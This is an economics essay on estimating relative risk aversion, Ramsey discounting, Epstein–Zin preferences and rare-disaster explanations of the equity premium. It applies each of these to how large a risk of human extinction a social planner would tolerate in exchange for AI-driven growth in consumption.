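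The largest recent review of risk aversion is Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova's *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), which covers 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. All the studies use data on consumption and investment returns, and estimate risk aversion separately from willingness to move consumption between years. After correcting for publication bias, Elminejad and colleagues put the average estimate at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

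Publication bias pushes up the published estimates of γ. When researchers find negative risk aversion, the result looks wrong, so they try another method or abandon the study. A γ of 30 is just as likely to be wrong, but they publish it because there is no obvious upper limit to check it against. Less precise studies produce extreme results more often, so this filter inflates their published estimates more.

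To correct for the bias, the reviewers measured how estimates rise with their standard errors and calculated what a perfectly precise study, with a standard error of zero, would find. In one calculation for economics, from an earlier version of the review titled *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), estimated risk aversion rose by about 1.4 points for each additional point of standard error. A study with a standard error of 5 would therefore report about 8 on average, and a perfectly precise one about 1.1. The uncorrected averages were 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance.

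Other corrections gave between 0.4 and 1.2 for economics and between 0.6 and 11 for finance. The reviewers' prediction for an ideal economics study was 1.2, with an interval from −10 to 13. The division between the two fields is also rough, since it depends on which journal published a study. Acland and Greenberg think publication bias is unlikely to matter much in their sample, partly because it contains many negative and insignificant estimates. But most of their data measure how people respond to interest rates, so the two reviews do not directly contradict each other.

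An average γ of 1 is exactly the boundary between utility with a ceiling and utility without one. The simplest correction gives a confidence interval of 0.65 to 2.06. At the lower limit, the tolerable risk is 37 percent for a tenfold rise in consumption and 100 percent for infinite consumption. At the upper limit, it is 13 percent and 14 percent. Elminejad and colleagues warn against treating their result as support for log utility, which would require γ to be 1 in studies of saving as well, where the evidence points to about 3.

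The table applies the acceptance rule for the one-off gamble to the main estimates, with a year of life worth six years of consumption.

| Evidence | γ | Tolerable risk, tenfold rise | Tolerable risk, infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chetty, hours of work | 0.7–1.0 | 28–35% | 100% |
| Layard and colleagues, life satisfaction | 1.26 | 22% | 39% |
| Groom and Maddison, income tax | 1.52 | 18% | 24% |
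| Groom and Maddison, saving | 1.58 | 17% | 22% |
| Groom and Maddison, insurance | 2.19 | 12% | 12% |
| Acland and Greenberg, 158 studies | 1.61 | 17% | 21% |
| Elminejad and colleagues, economics | 1 | 28% | 100% |
| Elminejad and colleagues, finance | 2–7 | 3–13% | 3–14% |

### What experts and governments use

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked more than 200 experts how governments should compare present and future costs. Groom and Maddison report that the average recommended γ was 1.3 and the median was 1. More than three quarters of the experts could accept a discount rate of 2 percent, but most did not use the standard formula to reach their rate, so this does not mean that they agreed about γ. Acland and Greenberg doubt that even an expert could guess γ without relying on earlier studies or working backwards from a preferred discount rate. The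 survey is therefore better evidence of professional opinion than of how utility changes with consumption.

The formula, which Frank Ramsey published in 1928, is

discount rate = impatience + γ × growth rate.

If people in the future are richer, an extra pound will do less for them than for people today, and γ determines how much less. The British Treasury's *Green Book*, its manual for judging public projects, added 1.5 percent for impatience to a γ of 1 multiplied by growth of 2 percent, giving a discount rate of 3.5 percent. With Groom and Maddison's γ of about 1.5, the rate would be 4.5 percent. The 2018 edition kept the 3.5 percent rate but used the happiness estimate of about 1.3 to weight benefits to rich and poor. An official French report recommended a γ of 2 in 2005.

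In November 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget published guidance on regulation that gave agencies a γ of 1.4 for weighting costs and benefits by income. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to withdraw it and restore the 2003 guidance, which bases its discount rates of 3 and 7 percent on market returns and does not require a value for γ.

Governments choose these values of γ for roads, flood defences and pollution rules, which change people's consumption by a small percentage. For such projects, using γ = 1 instead of 1.5 changes the discount rate by about a percentage point. An official can accept that difference without endorsing a 100 percent risk of extinction as tolerable.

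### From ordinary incomes to a tenfold gain

According to Acland and Greenberg, the median American household had an income of $78,400 in 2021, and a household at the 95th percentile had $272,000, about 3.5 times as much. A tenfold rise would take the median household to $784,000. Few of the studies provide much evidence about life at that level. Layard and colleagues dropped the top and bottom 5 percent of observations by income, because many looked like errors or unusual years and showed no clear relationship with happiness. Studies of saving follow small changes in spending from one quarter to the next.

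The lower γ is, the more the result depends on incomes outside the data. At γ = 3, a household gets 93 percent of the utility gain from a tenfold rise in consumption by the time its consumption has multiplied by 3.5. The share is 79 percent at γ = 2 and 54 percent under log utility. A planner with γ = 3 can therefore rely mostly on a range in which many people already live, while under log utility nearly half of the gain comes from beyond it.

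Acland and Greenberg do not apply their formula at the extremes. At γ = 1.6, a dollar is worth more than 1,500 times as much to a household with $5,000 a year as to one with $500,000. To avoid controversy, they limit the weights in their applied work to between 0.5 and 5 times the weight of a median household. The lower limit applies to incomes above about $121,000 and raises the weight of a household at the 95th percentile from 0.14 to 0.5. If marginal utility really stopped falling at $121,000, the tolerable risk for a tenfold rise would be 43 percent instead of 17. Utility functions whose curvature changes with wealth can produce differences this large while fitting today's data equally well.

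The long decline in working hours is a partial exception. At 2 percent growth a year, incomes rise about sevenfold in a century, and Chetty's calculation from that period gives a γ below 2. But education, taxes, household work and the goods people could buy also changed over those years. The calculation covers people who became rich gradually, and only up to the incomes of about 2000.

### Why uncertainty about γ does not average out

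Suppose a planner thinks that γ is equally likely to be 1.01 or 3, and that today's utility is 6 in either case. Infinite consumption would add 1/0.01, or 100, to utility if γ is 1.01, and 1/2, or 0.5, if γ is 3. The expected gain is

(100 + 0.5) / 2 = 50.25,

and the tolerable risk is

50.25 / (6 + 50.25) = 89%.

If the planner were sure that γ is 3, the tolerable risk would be 7.7 percent, and if they were sure that it is 1.01, it would be 94.3 percent. If they were unsure which is right, the tolerable risk would be well above the midpoint of these figures, because the possible gain is 200 times as large when γ is 1.01 as when it is 3. Using the average γ of about 2 would miss this effect and give 14 percent.

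The next table shows how the answer changes with the probability that γ is 1.01 and not 3.

| Probability that γ = 1.01 | Tenfold rise | Hundredfold rise | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 19.9% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 13.0% | 63.5% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 29.4% | 89.3% |
| 100% | 27.5% | 42.9% | 94.3% |

For a tenfold rise in consumption, the tolerable risk under uncertainty is roughly the average of the tolerable risks at each value of γ. The 50 percent row gives 18.8 percent, close to the midpoint between 7.6 and 27.5 percent. For infinite consumption, even a 1 percent chance that γ is 1.01 more than doubles the tolerable risk. Jones's model with 10 percent growth lies between these cases. In that model, a planner who thinks the two values of γ equally likely would accept a 23 percent risk, compared with 1.9 percent at γ = 3 and 35 percent at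 γ = 1.01.

The problem of infinite expected gain is worse when γ can take any value in a continuous range. Suppose γ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3. The values from 1.5 to 2 add about 0.35 to the expected gain. The values from 1.25 to 1.5 are half as likely, but the gains there are twice as large, so they also add 0.35. The same is true of the values from 1.125 to 1.25 and of each further halving of the distance to 1, so the expected gain is infinite. The planner therefore accepts any risk short of certain extinction, even though utility has a ceiling at every value in the range except 1.

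If the planner instead considers only the values in Acland and Greenberg's confidence interval, 1.18 to 2.05, and treats them as equally likely, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption is 25 percent, close to the 21 percent for their central estimate. The answer is 25 or 100 percent depending on how the planner treats values just above 1, which are unlikely given the data but can't be excluded.

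### Should the lowest γ decide?

One argument that it should is that a planner who ignores the possibility that extra consumption is enormously valuable ignores most of what is at stake. Doctors similarly recommend treatments that probably won't work when the possible benefit is large enough. Expected utility doesn't always favour low curvature, either. If a gamble could cut consumption to a tenth of today's level, the loss would be 49.5 at γ = 3 but only 2.3 at γ = 1.01, so the high value would dominate and make the planner more cautious. In the AI gamble, the bad outcome is death, which is a loss of 6 under either value, so γ affects only the size of the gain.

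One weakness of the argument is that it depends on consumption levels far above any that studies have observed. At γ = 1.01, more than 95 percent of the utility from infinite consumption arrives after people have become a hundred times as rich as today. The 50 percent probability may be a reasonable summary of the evidence about ordinary incomes, but the calculation uses it as the probability that the same γ holds at every level of consumption. A planner could think that γ is quite likely to be about 1 today but very unlikely to stay there as consumption grows without limit. That belief would remove most of the domination without discarding any data.

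The calculation also needs a common unit for utility under the two hypotheses, and we can't infer one from people's choices alone. Setting today's utility to 6 in both cases assumes that a year of ordinary life is equally good whichever γ is right. Suppose the planner assumes instead that a year of unlimited consumption is equally good in both cases, and sets its utility to 1. A year of ordinary life then has a utility of 6/106, or 0.06, at γ = 1.01 and 6/6.5, or 0.92, at γ = 3. The average is 0.49, so the tolerable risk is 51 percent. The first choice of unit seems more natural, since people know what ordinary life is like and nobody has experienced unlimited consumption. Even so, the difference between 89 and 51 percent comes entirely from an assumption that we can't test by estimating γ.

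The strongest objection to the rule is that it makes evidence almost irrelevant in the infinite case. Any smooth probability distribution over γ that reaches down to 1 gives the same answer as complete confidence in log utility. Even a thousand new studies pointing to γ = 2 would not change that answer unless they ruled out values near 1 entirely. Beckstead and Thomas's argument about recklessness applies here too, since a tiny probability of an unlimited prize would outweigh almost certain extinction. A planner who rejects log utility because of what it implies about a singularity has the same reason to reject an average that implies the same thing.

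The case against averaging over γ is much weaker for a tenfold rise in consumption. The possible gains differ by a factor of less than five, and changing the unit lowers the tolerable risk only from 18.8 to 17.6 percent. Better evidence would still change the decision. Acland and Greenberg's interval for γ gives tolerable risks from 13 to 24 percent. A planner could reasonably average over that interval, while treating any result for unlimited consumption as a product of the assumptions about γ near 1.

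The averages would mean something different if γ varied between people. Suppose half of the population had a γ of 1.01 and the other half a γ of 3. A planner using the same calculation would accept an 89 percent risk of killing everyone in exchange for infinite consumption, although half of the people would refuse any risk above 7.7 percent. Their refusal would reflect their own preferences rather than an error that further research could correct.

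## Separating aversion to risk from patience about consumption

CRRA utility implies that anyone who dislikes gambles also dislikes unequal consumption over time, but the two attitudes are barely related in surveys. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this limit of their model and add that it is unclear how people's differing attitudes of either kind would combine into humanity's overall preference.

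In 1989 the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a formula that gives aversion to risk and patience about consumption separate parameters. Climate and finance researchers now use it widely. It also changes the answer to the AI gamble, but only after one has decided how bad death is, which the standard version of the formula represents poorly.

### Two parameters instead of one

Epstein–Zin preferences work backwards from the future. The value of life from this year on depends on this year's consumption and on the value of life from next year on:

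V_t = [(1 − β) · c_t^(1−γ) + β · M_t^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ)),

M_t = (E[V_{t+1}^(1−α)])^(1/(1−α)).

Here V_t is the value of the whole future from year t, expressed as the steady yearly consumption that would be equally good. Consumption in year t is c_t, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. E is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. M_t is the certain future the person would accept in exchange for the uncertain one. The new parameter, α, measures aversion to risk, and γ now measures only reluctance to shift consumption between years. If α equals γ, the formula reduces to CRRA utility.

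Suppose Anna and Ben both have a γ of 2, so they would shift consumption between years on the same terms, but Anna has an α of 2 and Ben an α of 5. Each lives on $40,000 a year in the first half of life and has an equal chance of living on $40,000 or $80,000 a year in the second. Anna finds that uncertain second half as good as a certain $53,300 a year, while Ben finds it only as good as a certain $46,900. Over the whole of life, ignoring impatience, Anna's prospects are worth a steady $45,700 a year and Ben's $43,200. They would make identical choices about safe savings, so a researcher who studied only those choices could not detect the difference in α.

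Oddly, this separation can make early information valuable even to someone who can't act on it. If Ben could learn at the start of life which income he will get, his prospects would be worth $44,400 instead of $43,200. He would then face a gamble between whole lives worth $40,000 and $53,300, which is narrower than one between $40,000 and $80,000. Anna would gain nothing from learning early. Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020) note in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* that Epstein–Zin preferences favour early knowledge in this way whenever α is greater than γ.

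### What the separation changes in climate models

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes climate policy as the setting where tying risk aversion to patience about consumption is least attractive. Cutting emissions moves consumption from today to later generations and also insures against disaster, and a planner may care about one of these effects more than the other.

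Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2017), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk*, built a model that separates aversion to risk from patience about consumption. They added random productivity shocks and a tipping point, such as the irreversible melting of an ice sheet, to DICE, William Nordhaus's standard model of the economy and the climate. Warming makes the tipping point more likely in any given year, and crossing it permanently lowers output. They calculated the social cost of carbon, the economic loss from one more ton of carbon in the atmosphere, for many combinations of α and γ. Some versions took tens of thousands of processor hours on a supercomputer. Cai and Lontzek (2019) published the work in a journal as *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*.

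The table gives some of the 2017 results for the year 2005, in dollars per ton of carbon. The tipping points it covers take about five years to unfold.

| Source of risk | γ = 2, α = 2 | γ = 2, α = 10 | γ = 0.67, α = 2 | γ = 0.67, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random growth, no tipping point | 39 | 60 | 86 | 61 |
| Tipping point, 2.5% of output lost | 61 | 61 | 128 | 132 |
| Tipping point, 10% of output lost | 74 | 87 | 275 | 349 |
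| Tipping point, 10% lost on average, exact loss uncertain | 75 | 107 | 285 | 413 |

Only the first column of results is possible under CRRA. When the catastrophe is small, aversion to risk (α) hardly affects the cost of carbon. When the catastrophe reduces output by a tenth, raising α from 2 to 10 increases the cost of carbon by 18 percent at γ = 2 and 27 percent at γ = 0.67. Uncertainty about the size of the loss adds $1 in the CRRA case, but $64 when the planner is both very averse to risk and willing to shift consumption over time.

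Lowering γ has a larger effect than raising α. With a 10 percent loss and α = 2, lowering γ raises the cost of carbon from $74 to $275, because a planner with a low γ is more willing to give up consumption now for descendants who will be richer. A researcher who used CRRA and raised γ to represent greater fear of catastrophe would also make the planner care less about those descendants, and could conclude that a more fearful planner should do less about the climate.

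Greater aversion to risk can also either raise or lower the cost of carbon. With random growth and no tipping point, a higher α raises it at γ = 2 and lowers it at γ = 0.67. A very risk-averse planner concentrates on the futures in which productivity declines. If the planner also dislikes uneven consumption, those futures are a reason to save more today, including by cutting emissions. If not, the planner has less reason to save in any form.

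In the main case of Cai and colleagues' paper, where α = 10 and γ = 0.67, adding a tipping point with an average loss of 5 percent doubles the cost of carbon from $94 to $188. The increase comes from the tipping point rather than the preferences alone, because the $94 figure already assumes the same γ, and α has no effect without risk.

An α of 10 causes no trouble in these models because their worst outcome is a somewhat poorer world, whereas the AI gamble could end with nobody alive.

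### Extra aversion to risk in the AI gamble

The simplest way to add risk aversion to the AI gamble is to value each future as if it were certain, and then apply a penalty for risk. Let V be the average yearly utility of a future, with death at zero. Under log utility, with a year of life worth six years of consumption, V is 6 for a society that stays at today's level and 6 + log 55, or 10.0, for one that becomes 55 times as rich. A more cautious planner could average V^k over the possible outcomes instead of V, where k is between 0 and 1. The ranking of certain futures stays the same, because a higher V always means a higher V^k.

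The planner now accepts the gamble if (1 − p) · V_rich^k is at least V_today^k, so the tolerable risk is

p* = 1 − (V_today / V_rich)^k.

For the 55-fold gain, the tolerable risk is 40 percent at k = 1 and 23 percent at k = 0.5. The table lists other values.

| γ | 55-fold gain, k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 | Infinite gain, k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 23% | 12% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
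| 1.5 | 22% | 12% | 6.1% | 25% | 13% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 14% | 7.3% | 3.7% | 14% | 7.4% | 3.8% |

Halving k cuts the tolerable risk by nearly half, except with log utility and infinite consumption. In that case V_rich has no limit, and neither does any positive power of it, so the planner still accepts every risk short of certain extinction. At γ = 2, V cannot exceed 7 for any k. With this transform, the limit comes entirely from the curvature of utility over consumption, and the extra aversion to risk lowers the planner's tolerance without adding a limit of its own.

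Part of the fall from 40 to 23 percent occurs because the planner also values life more highly. A small probability ε of death lowers the average of V^k by ε · V^k, while a small gain in V raises it by k · V^(k−1) per unit. The planner would therefore give up ε · V/k to remove the risk, which at k = 0.5 is twice as much as at k = 1. With V still at 6, this planner values a year of life at 12 years of consumption, double the figure that Jones took from the value of a statistical life. For a year of life to be worth 6 years of consumption again, V today has to be 3. The tolerable risk for the 55-fold gain is then 35 percent, so about two thirds of the original fall came from valuing life more highly and a third from greater caution about large risks.

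### Why death breaks the standard form

The standard Epstein–Zin formula measures V in consumption, and the obvious value for death is zero, since the dead consume nothing. If α is above 1, this makes death infinitely bad. At α = 2, the certain equivalent of the AI gamble is

M = 1 / [(1 − p) / V_rich + p / V_dead].

Suppose the bad outcome has a probability of one in a thousand and means surviving on a millionth of today's consumption. Even if the good outcome is infinite consumption, M is only a thousandth of today's consumption. M approaches zero as consumption in the bad outcome does, so if extinction counts as zero consumption, no good outcome can make up for even the smallest chance of it.

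Such a strict rule can't help a planner choose, because declining the AI also leaves some chance of extinction, from an asteroid for instance, so both options are worth zero.

Researchers who study household saving usually set α above 1 and leave death out of the average. Bommier and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to treating death as infinitely good. At α = 2, the formula becomes M = V/(1 − p), so a 50 percent chance of extinction would be as welcome as a doubling of consumption. The mistake is easy to miss in work on pensions, where nobody chooses their own risk of death. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm observe that the standard theory of investment under uncertain survival doesn't require people to be better off alive than dead, although the compensation people demand for taking mortal risks implies that they value life highly.

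### Keeping aversion to death below 1

Cordoba and Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, use Epstein–Zin preferences to study health and longevity, and argue that they fit the evidence on the value of life better than ordinary expected utility. They keep death at zero and assume that α is below 1. The certain equivalent of a gamble with death is then

M = (1 − p)^(1/(1−α)) · V,

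which is positive for any p below 1. At α = 5/6, for example, a 1 percent chance of death lowers the value of the future by about 6 percent, which matches Jones's value of a year of life. For a tenfold rise in consumption, the tolerable risk is 32 percent, slightly more than under log utility.

This repair removes the infinite penalty for death, but it also removes the ceiling. V is measured in consumption, so if consumption becomes infinite at once, V does too, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. A high γ doesn't change this, because it affects only how people compare one year with another.

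An α below 1 is also hard to reconcile with how people invest. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2012), in *Health and (Other) Asset Holdings*, avoid this conflict by modeling separate aversions to the risks of losing money, falling ill and dying, of which only the last has to stay below 1. They see no reason for people to dislike the three kinds of risk equally. Their estimates, from American survey data on spending, investments, health care and insurance, support separate parameters and an aversion to death risk between 0 and 1.

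On this view, share prices and insurance provide little evidence about how much extinction risk to accept. The same idea could separate the risk of one person's death from the risk of everyone's. Growiec and Prettner cite Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that evolution should have made people more averse to dangers that strike everyone together than to equally large dangers that strike individuals separately. Growiec and Prettner suggest that a higher discount rate can represent this, but when γ is above 1, a higher rate makes the planner in their model accept more risk of immediate extinction. Raising the aversion to death does have the intended effect. For a tenfold gain, an increase from 5/6 to 0.9 lowers the tolerable risk from 32 to 21 percent.

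Bommier and colleagues object that both models imply absurd choices when γ is above 1, as most estimates from saving suggest it is. If someone with γ = 2 and α = 0.5 has a fixed sum to spend over two periods and a 10 percent chance of living to see the second, the formula implies that they should save 91 percent of the money, leaving interest and impatience aside. Saving half would be better whether they live or die. The problem is worse with realistic mortality, because everyone eventually reaches an age they cannot survive, and when γ is above 1, a future worth zero makes the present worth zero too.

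Hugonnier and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that the chance of dying does not keep rising with age. Cordoba and Ripoll include a measure of health that declines with age, but Bommier and colleagues show that better health then makes people in their model worse off when γ is above 1. The objection has less force against an AI gamble that humanity faces only once, but it would matter for a planner who faces a risk every year.

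### A finite penalty for death

Bommier and colleagues propose a different formula, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1995 under the name of risk-sensitive preferences. It measures V in utility, sets death at zero and calculates the certain equivalent of a gamble as

M = −(1/a) · log E[e^(−a·V)],

where a is the strength of the extra aversion to risk. As a approaches zero, M becomes the ordinary average of V. Death contributes e^0, or 1, to the expectation, so the penalty is finite for any a and any γ. The formula also never recommends an action when another would turn out better in every case, which rules out advice like saving 91 percent. Among formulas of this general kind that separate the two attitudes, it is the only one with that property.

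For the AI gamble, it has a consequence that V^k lacks. If consumption becomes infinite and utility has no ceiling, the survivors contribute e^(−∞), or zero, to the expectation and the dead contribute 1. The expectation is therefore p, and the planner accepts only if

p ≤ e^(−a · V_today).

So the tolerable risk has a limit even under log utility. Suppose that a is 1 and that people still pay six years of consumption per year of life to avoid small risks of death. V_today is then log 7, or 1.95, and the limit is one in seven, the same as under CRRA with γ = 2. The limits match because e^(−V) is proportional to 1/c when V is log c plus a constant, and the CRRA formula for γ = 2 depends on consumption in the same way. A planner can therefore accept uneven consumption over time as readily as log utility implies and still refuse to take a large risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth.

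The strongest empirical argument for the formula concerns annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives. Few people buy them, although they protect against outliving one's savings. If death is worse than life, cautious people try to make an early death less bad by spending more while they are young and leaving something to their heirs, and an annuity helps with neither. Bommier and colleagues fitted their model to the value of a statistical life and could explain low demand for annuities together with realistic levels of wealth and share ownership. Models in which death is better than life instead predict that cautious people buy more annuities.

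When γ is constant and above 1, very poor lives still rank below death. The paper suggests avoiding this by assuming that people become more willing to shift consumption between years as their consumption approaches zero.

### Two parameters in Jones's growth model

No AI extinction model from 2025 or 2026 appears to use Epstein–Zin preferences. Growiec and Prettner list only a few predecessors, Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner with Philip Trammell, all of whom used CRRA. But Jones's model is easy to extend to two parameters. In it, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and the planner discounts at 2 percent.

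The calculation has two steps. The first uses γ to find the steady consumption, S, that would be as good as a future growing at rate g:

S = [1 + (γ − 1) · g/r]^(1/(γ−1)), or e^(g/r) when γ = 1.

At γ = 2, ordinary growth is as good as constant consumption at 2 times today's level, and AI growth is as good as constant consumption at 6 times today's level. The second step applies the acceptance rule to these numbers, with α replacing γ in the utility function. This step gives death a finite value, set so that a year of life at today's consumption is worth six years of consumption. If α is 1, the two futures have utilities of 6 + log 2 = 6.69 and 6 + log 6 = 7.79, and the tolerable risk is 14 percent.

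| Aversion to risk | 10% growth, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | Singularity, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 36% | 14% | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| α = 2 | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| α = 3 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Where α and γ are equal, the results match Jones's, except that he used 1.01 in place of 1. The other cells show that most of the caution he found at high curvature comes from aversion to risk. Raising α from 1 to 3 with γ at 2 cuts the tolerable risk for 10 percent growth from 14 to 1.7 percent, while raising γ from 1 to 3 with α at 2 lowers it only from 5.2 to 4.1 percent.

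In the bottom row, a higher γ even makes the planner slightly more willing to gamble. Ordinary growth at 2 percent is worth as much as constant consumption at 2.7 times today's level when γ = 1, but only 1.7 times when γ = 3, because a planner with a high γ gives more weight to the early, poorer years. This leaves more of the possible gain to come from AI.

Here the limit on the value of infinite consumption also depends on α. With V^k, a γ of 2 was enough to impose that limit. The first step now converts utility back into consumption, which removes the limit, and only an α above 1 restores it. Two planners who both have a γ of 3 and rank certain outcomes the same way could therefore accept very different risks for a singularity. A planner with an α of 1 would accept any risk, while one with an α of 2 would accept at most 8.2 percent.

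This makes it important to match each estimate to the right parameter. The average of about 3 from studies of saving and interest rates estimates γ, while Elminejad and colleagues' averages, about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, estimate α. With γ at 3, the tolerable risk for 10 percent growth is 9 percent if α is 1, 4.1 percent if it is 2 and 0.1 percent if it is 7. The disagreement between economists and financial researchers about risk aversion changes the tolerable risk by a factor of about 90, assuming that people's attitude to losing money is a guide to how much extinction risk they should accept.

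## What asset prices reveal about aversion to disaster

Many of the high estimates of γ in finance come from attempts to explain why shares have paid investors far more than safe bonds. If investors demand the extra return because they fear wars and depressions, its size is evidence of how bad they think it would be to become much poorer. Only people who live through a disaster can collect a return, so this evidence is about surviving poorer and not about dying. That limits its relevance to the AI gamble, even though it sounds more relevant than evidence from hours of work or income tax.

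### The equity premium puzzle

Between 1880 and 2004, American shares returned an average of 8.1 percent a year after inflation, while short-term government bills returned 1.5 percent (Barro 2006, *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*). Economists call the difference, here 6.6 percentage points, the equity premium. Across the G7 countries it averaged about 7 points.

Shares should pay more than bills because they tend to do badly when people are already consuming less. With CRRA utility and only ordinary ups and downs in the economy, the premium should equal γ times the variance of consumption growth. In rich countries since the 1950s, the standard deviation of growth has been about 2 percent a year, so the variance is 0.0004. At γ = 4, the premium should be 0.16 percent. To produce a premium of 7 percent, γ would have to be 175. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott drew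 attention to this mismatch in 1985, and it became known as the equity premium puzzle.

Raising γ to 10 gives a premium of only 0.4 percent and also makes the model's interest rate far too high. People who expect to be richer later want to borrow now, and a higher γ makes them want to borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. With growth of 2.5 percent and impatience of 3 percent a year, the model at γ = 10 implies a real interest rate of 26 percent, while actual bill rates have averaged less than 2 percent.

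### How a small chance of disaster moves the premium

In 1988 Thomas Rietz proposed that investors demand a high return on shares because they fear a rare collapse. Suppose that each year there is a 1.7 percent chance that consumption and share prices both halve, while bills keep their value. An investor who moves a dollar from bills to shares would lose 50 cents in the disaster. At γ = 3, money is worth 2³, or eight, times as much to people whose consumption has halved, so the loss hurts as much as losing $4 in an ordinary year. Multiplying by 1.7 percent gives 6.8 cents, which is what shares must pay on top of the bill rate in ordinary years. Disasters take back 0.85 cents of this on average, so the premium is about 6 percent. In general, if consumption and shares fall by a fraction b with probability p,

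premium = p · b · [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1].

The table uses a disaster probability of 1.7 percent a year.

| γ | Worth of a dollar after consumption halves | Premium if consumption halves | Premium if consumption falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 12.8% | 0.9% |

At γ = 3, a 50% fall produces ten times the premium of a 25% fall. The worst disasters therefore account for most of the premium, even if they are a small minority.

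Most economists thought Rietz had assumed disasters that were too frequent and too large. Barro checked by counting every fall of 15 percent or more in GDP per person in 35 countries during the twentieth century. Excluding slumps caused by demobilisation after wars, he found 60, or a 1.7 percent chance per country per year. The average fall was 29 percent. The United States lost 31 percent in the Great Depression, and Germany and Greece each lost 64 percent during or just after the Second World War.

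In his full model, bills also lose value in about 40 percent of disasters, mostly through inflation, which makes shares less bad by comparison and lowers the premium. Companies also borrow, which concentrates losses on shareholders and raises the premium by half. At γ = 4, the model gives a premium of 5.4 percent and a bill rate of 3.5 percent. At γ = 3, the premium is 2.4 percent and the bill rate is 6.1 percent. A premium of 7 percent requires a γ of 4.3.

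Barro's estimate of γ depends heavily on the size of the disasters. A γ of 3.3 would be enough to match the average equity premium if every disaster cut GDP by half, but γ would have to be 10 if every disaster cut it by a quarter. Only ten of Barro's 60 events were GDP falls of 45 percent or more, nearly all of them in the Second World War, so a few wartime economies largely determine his estimate. In *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (2011), Barro and Ursua extended the data to 28 countries for consumption and 40 for GDP, and again matched the average premium with a level of risk aversion they consider reasonable.

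### How secure is a γ of 3 or 4?

Mehra and Prescott replied to Rietz that if fear of disaster holds down interest rates, rates should fall whenever a disaster becomes more likely. In Barro's model with γ = 4, raising the yearly probability from 1.7 to 2.5 percent lowers the bill rate from 3.5 percent to slightly below zero. Yet real rates did not move as the theory predicts around the Cuban Missile Crisis. Barro answers that a nuclear war would probably also make governments default, which pushes up the rate on their bills, so the net effect could go either way. He thinks conventional wars are a better test. The expected real interest rate in the United States fell from 6.3 percent in 1860 to −6.6 percent in 1864, and was also negative during American involvement in both world wars. Vietnam was the main exception. Wartime rationing and price controls could also explain low rates, but Barro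 finds the pattern too common to be due to such special causes.

Christian Julliard and Anisha Ghosh doubt that disasters explain the premium at all. They calculate that if disasters were common and severe enough to explain it at a low γ, a premium as puzzling as the one we observe would be very unlikely. Barro defends his approach by arguing that one country's history is a poor guide to events this rare, which is why he used 35 countries. He also finds that excluding countries and periods with a disaster would raise the measured premium by just 0.4 points.

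Another weakness is that Barro treats the losses as permanent. Martin and Pindyck (2020) note in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that countries regain about half of the lost GDP on average. If investors expect a recovery, share prices need not fall as far as output, so explaining the same premium requires a higher γ or worse disasters.

In *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, Pindyck and Wang (2009) infer the risk of disaster from monthly returns on American shares between 1947 and 2008 rather than from historical disasters. The pattern of returns implies that a sudden loss occurs about every 16 months and destroys an average of 4 percent of the country's capital, which includes skills and know-how as well as buildings and machines. The implied yearly chance of a loss of 15 percent or more is 1.7 percent, the same as Barro's figure. In their model, which uses Epstein–Zin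 preferences, a premium of 6.6 percent implies an aversion to risk (α) of 3.1.

Most of this apparently independent confirmation has little to do with disasters. In Pindyck and Wang's formula, everyday fluctuations produce about 5.6 points of the 6.6-point premium, and sudden losses only 1 point. Everyday fluctuations contribute so much because the model makes consumption as volatile as share prices, with a standard deviation of 13.6 percent a year. With Barro's figure of 2 percent, they would produce a premium of about 0.1 points. Pindyck and Wang defend their choice by arguing that share prices carry more information about risk than national accounts do, but they concede that giving every variable the same volatility is a limitation of their simple model.

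The two papers also give different yearly chances of a very bad disaster, meaning a fall of 30 percent or more. The chance is about 0.7 percent in Barro's count and about 0.02 percent in Pindyck and Wang's estimates.

Other explanations fit the same prices without disasters. Pindyck and Wang mention Martin Weitzman's, in which investors don't know how variable returns are and demand a higher return for that uncertainty. Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron attribute the premium to slow, lasting changes in the growth rate, and use a risk aversion of about 10. The equity premium is therefore good evidence that investors demand a much higher return for bearing risk in shares, but weak evidence for any particular γ. Someone who already believes in Barro's disasters can infer a γ of around 4, while someone who doesn't could infer one more than twice as high, or conclude that the premium has little to do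 with the curvature of utility.

### What it would be worth paying to avoid disasters

According to Martin and Pindyck, Barro estimated in 2009 that a society would give up about 20 percent of GDP every year to be free of such disasters. He used a 1.7 percent yearly probability of disaster and a risk aversion of 4. Removing ordinary business cycles was worth very little in comparison.

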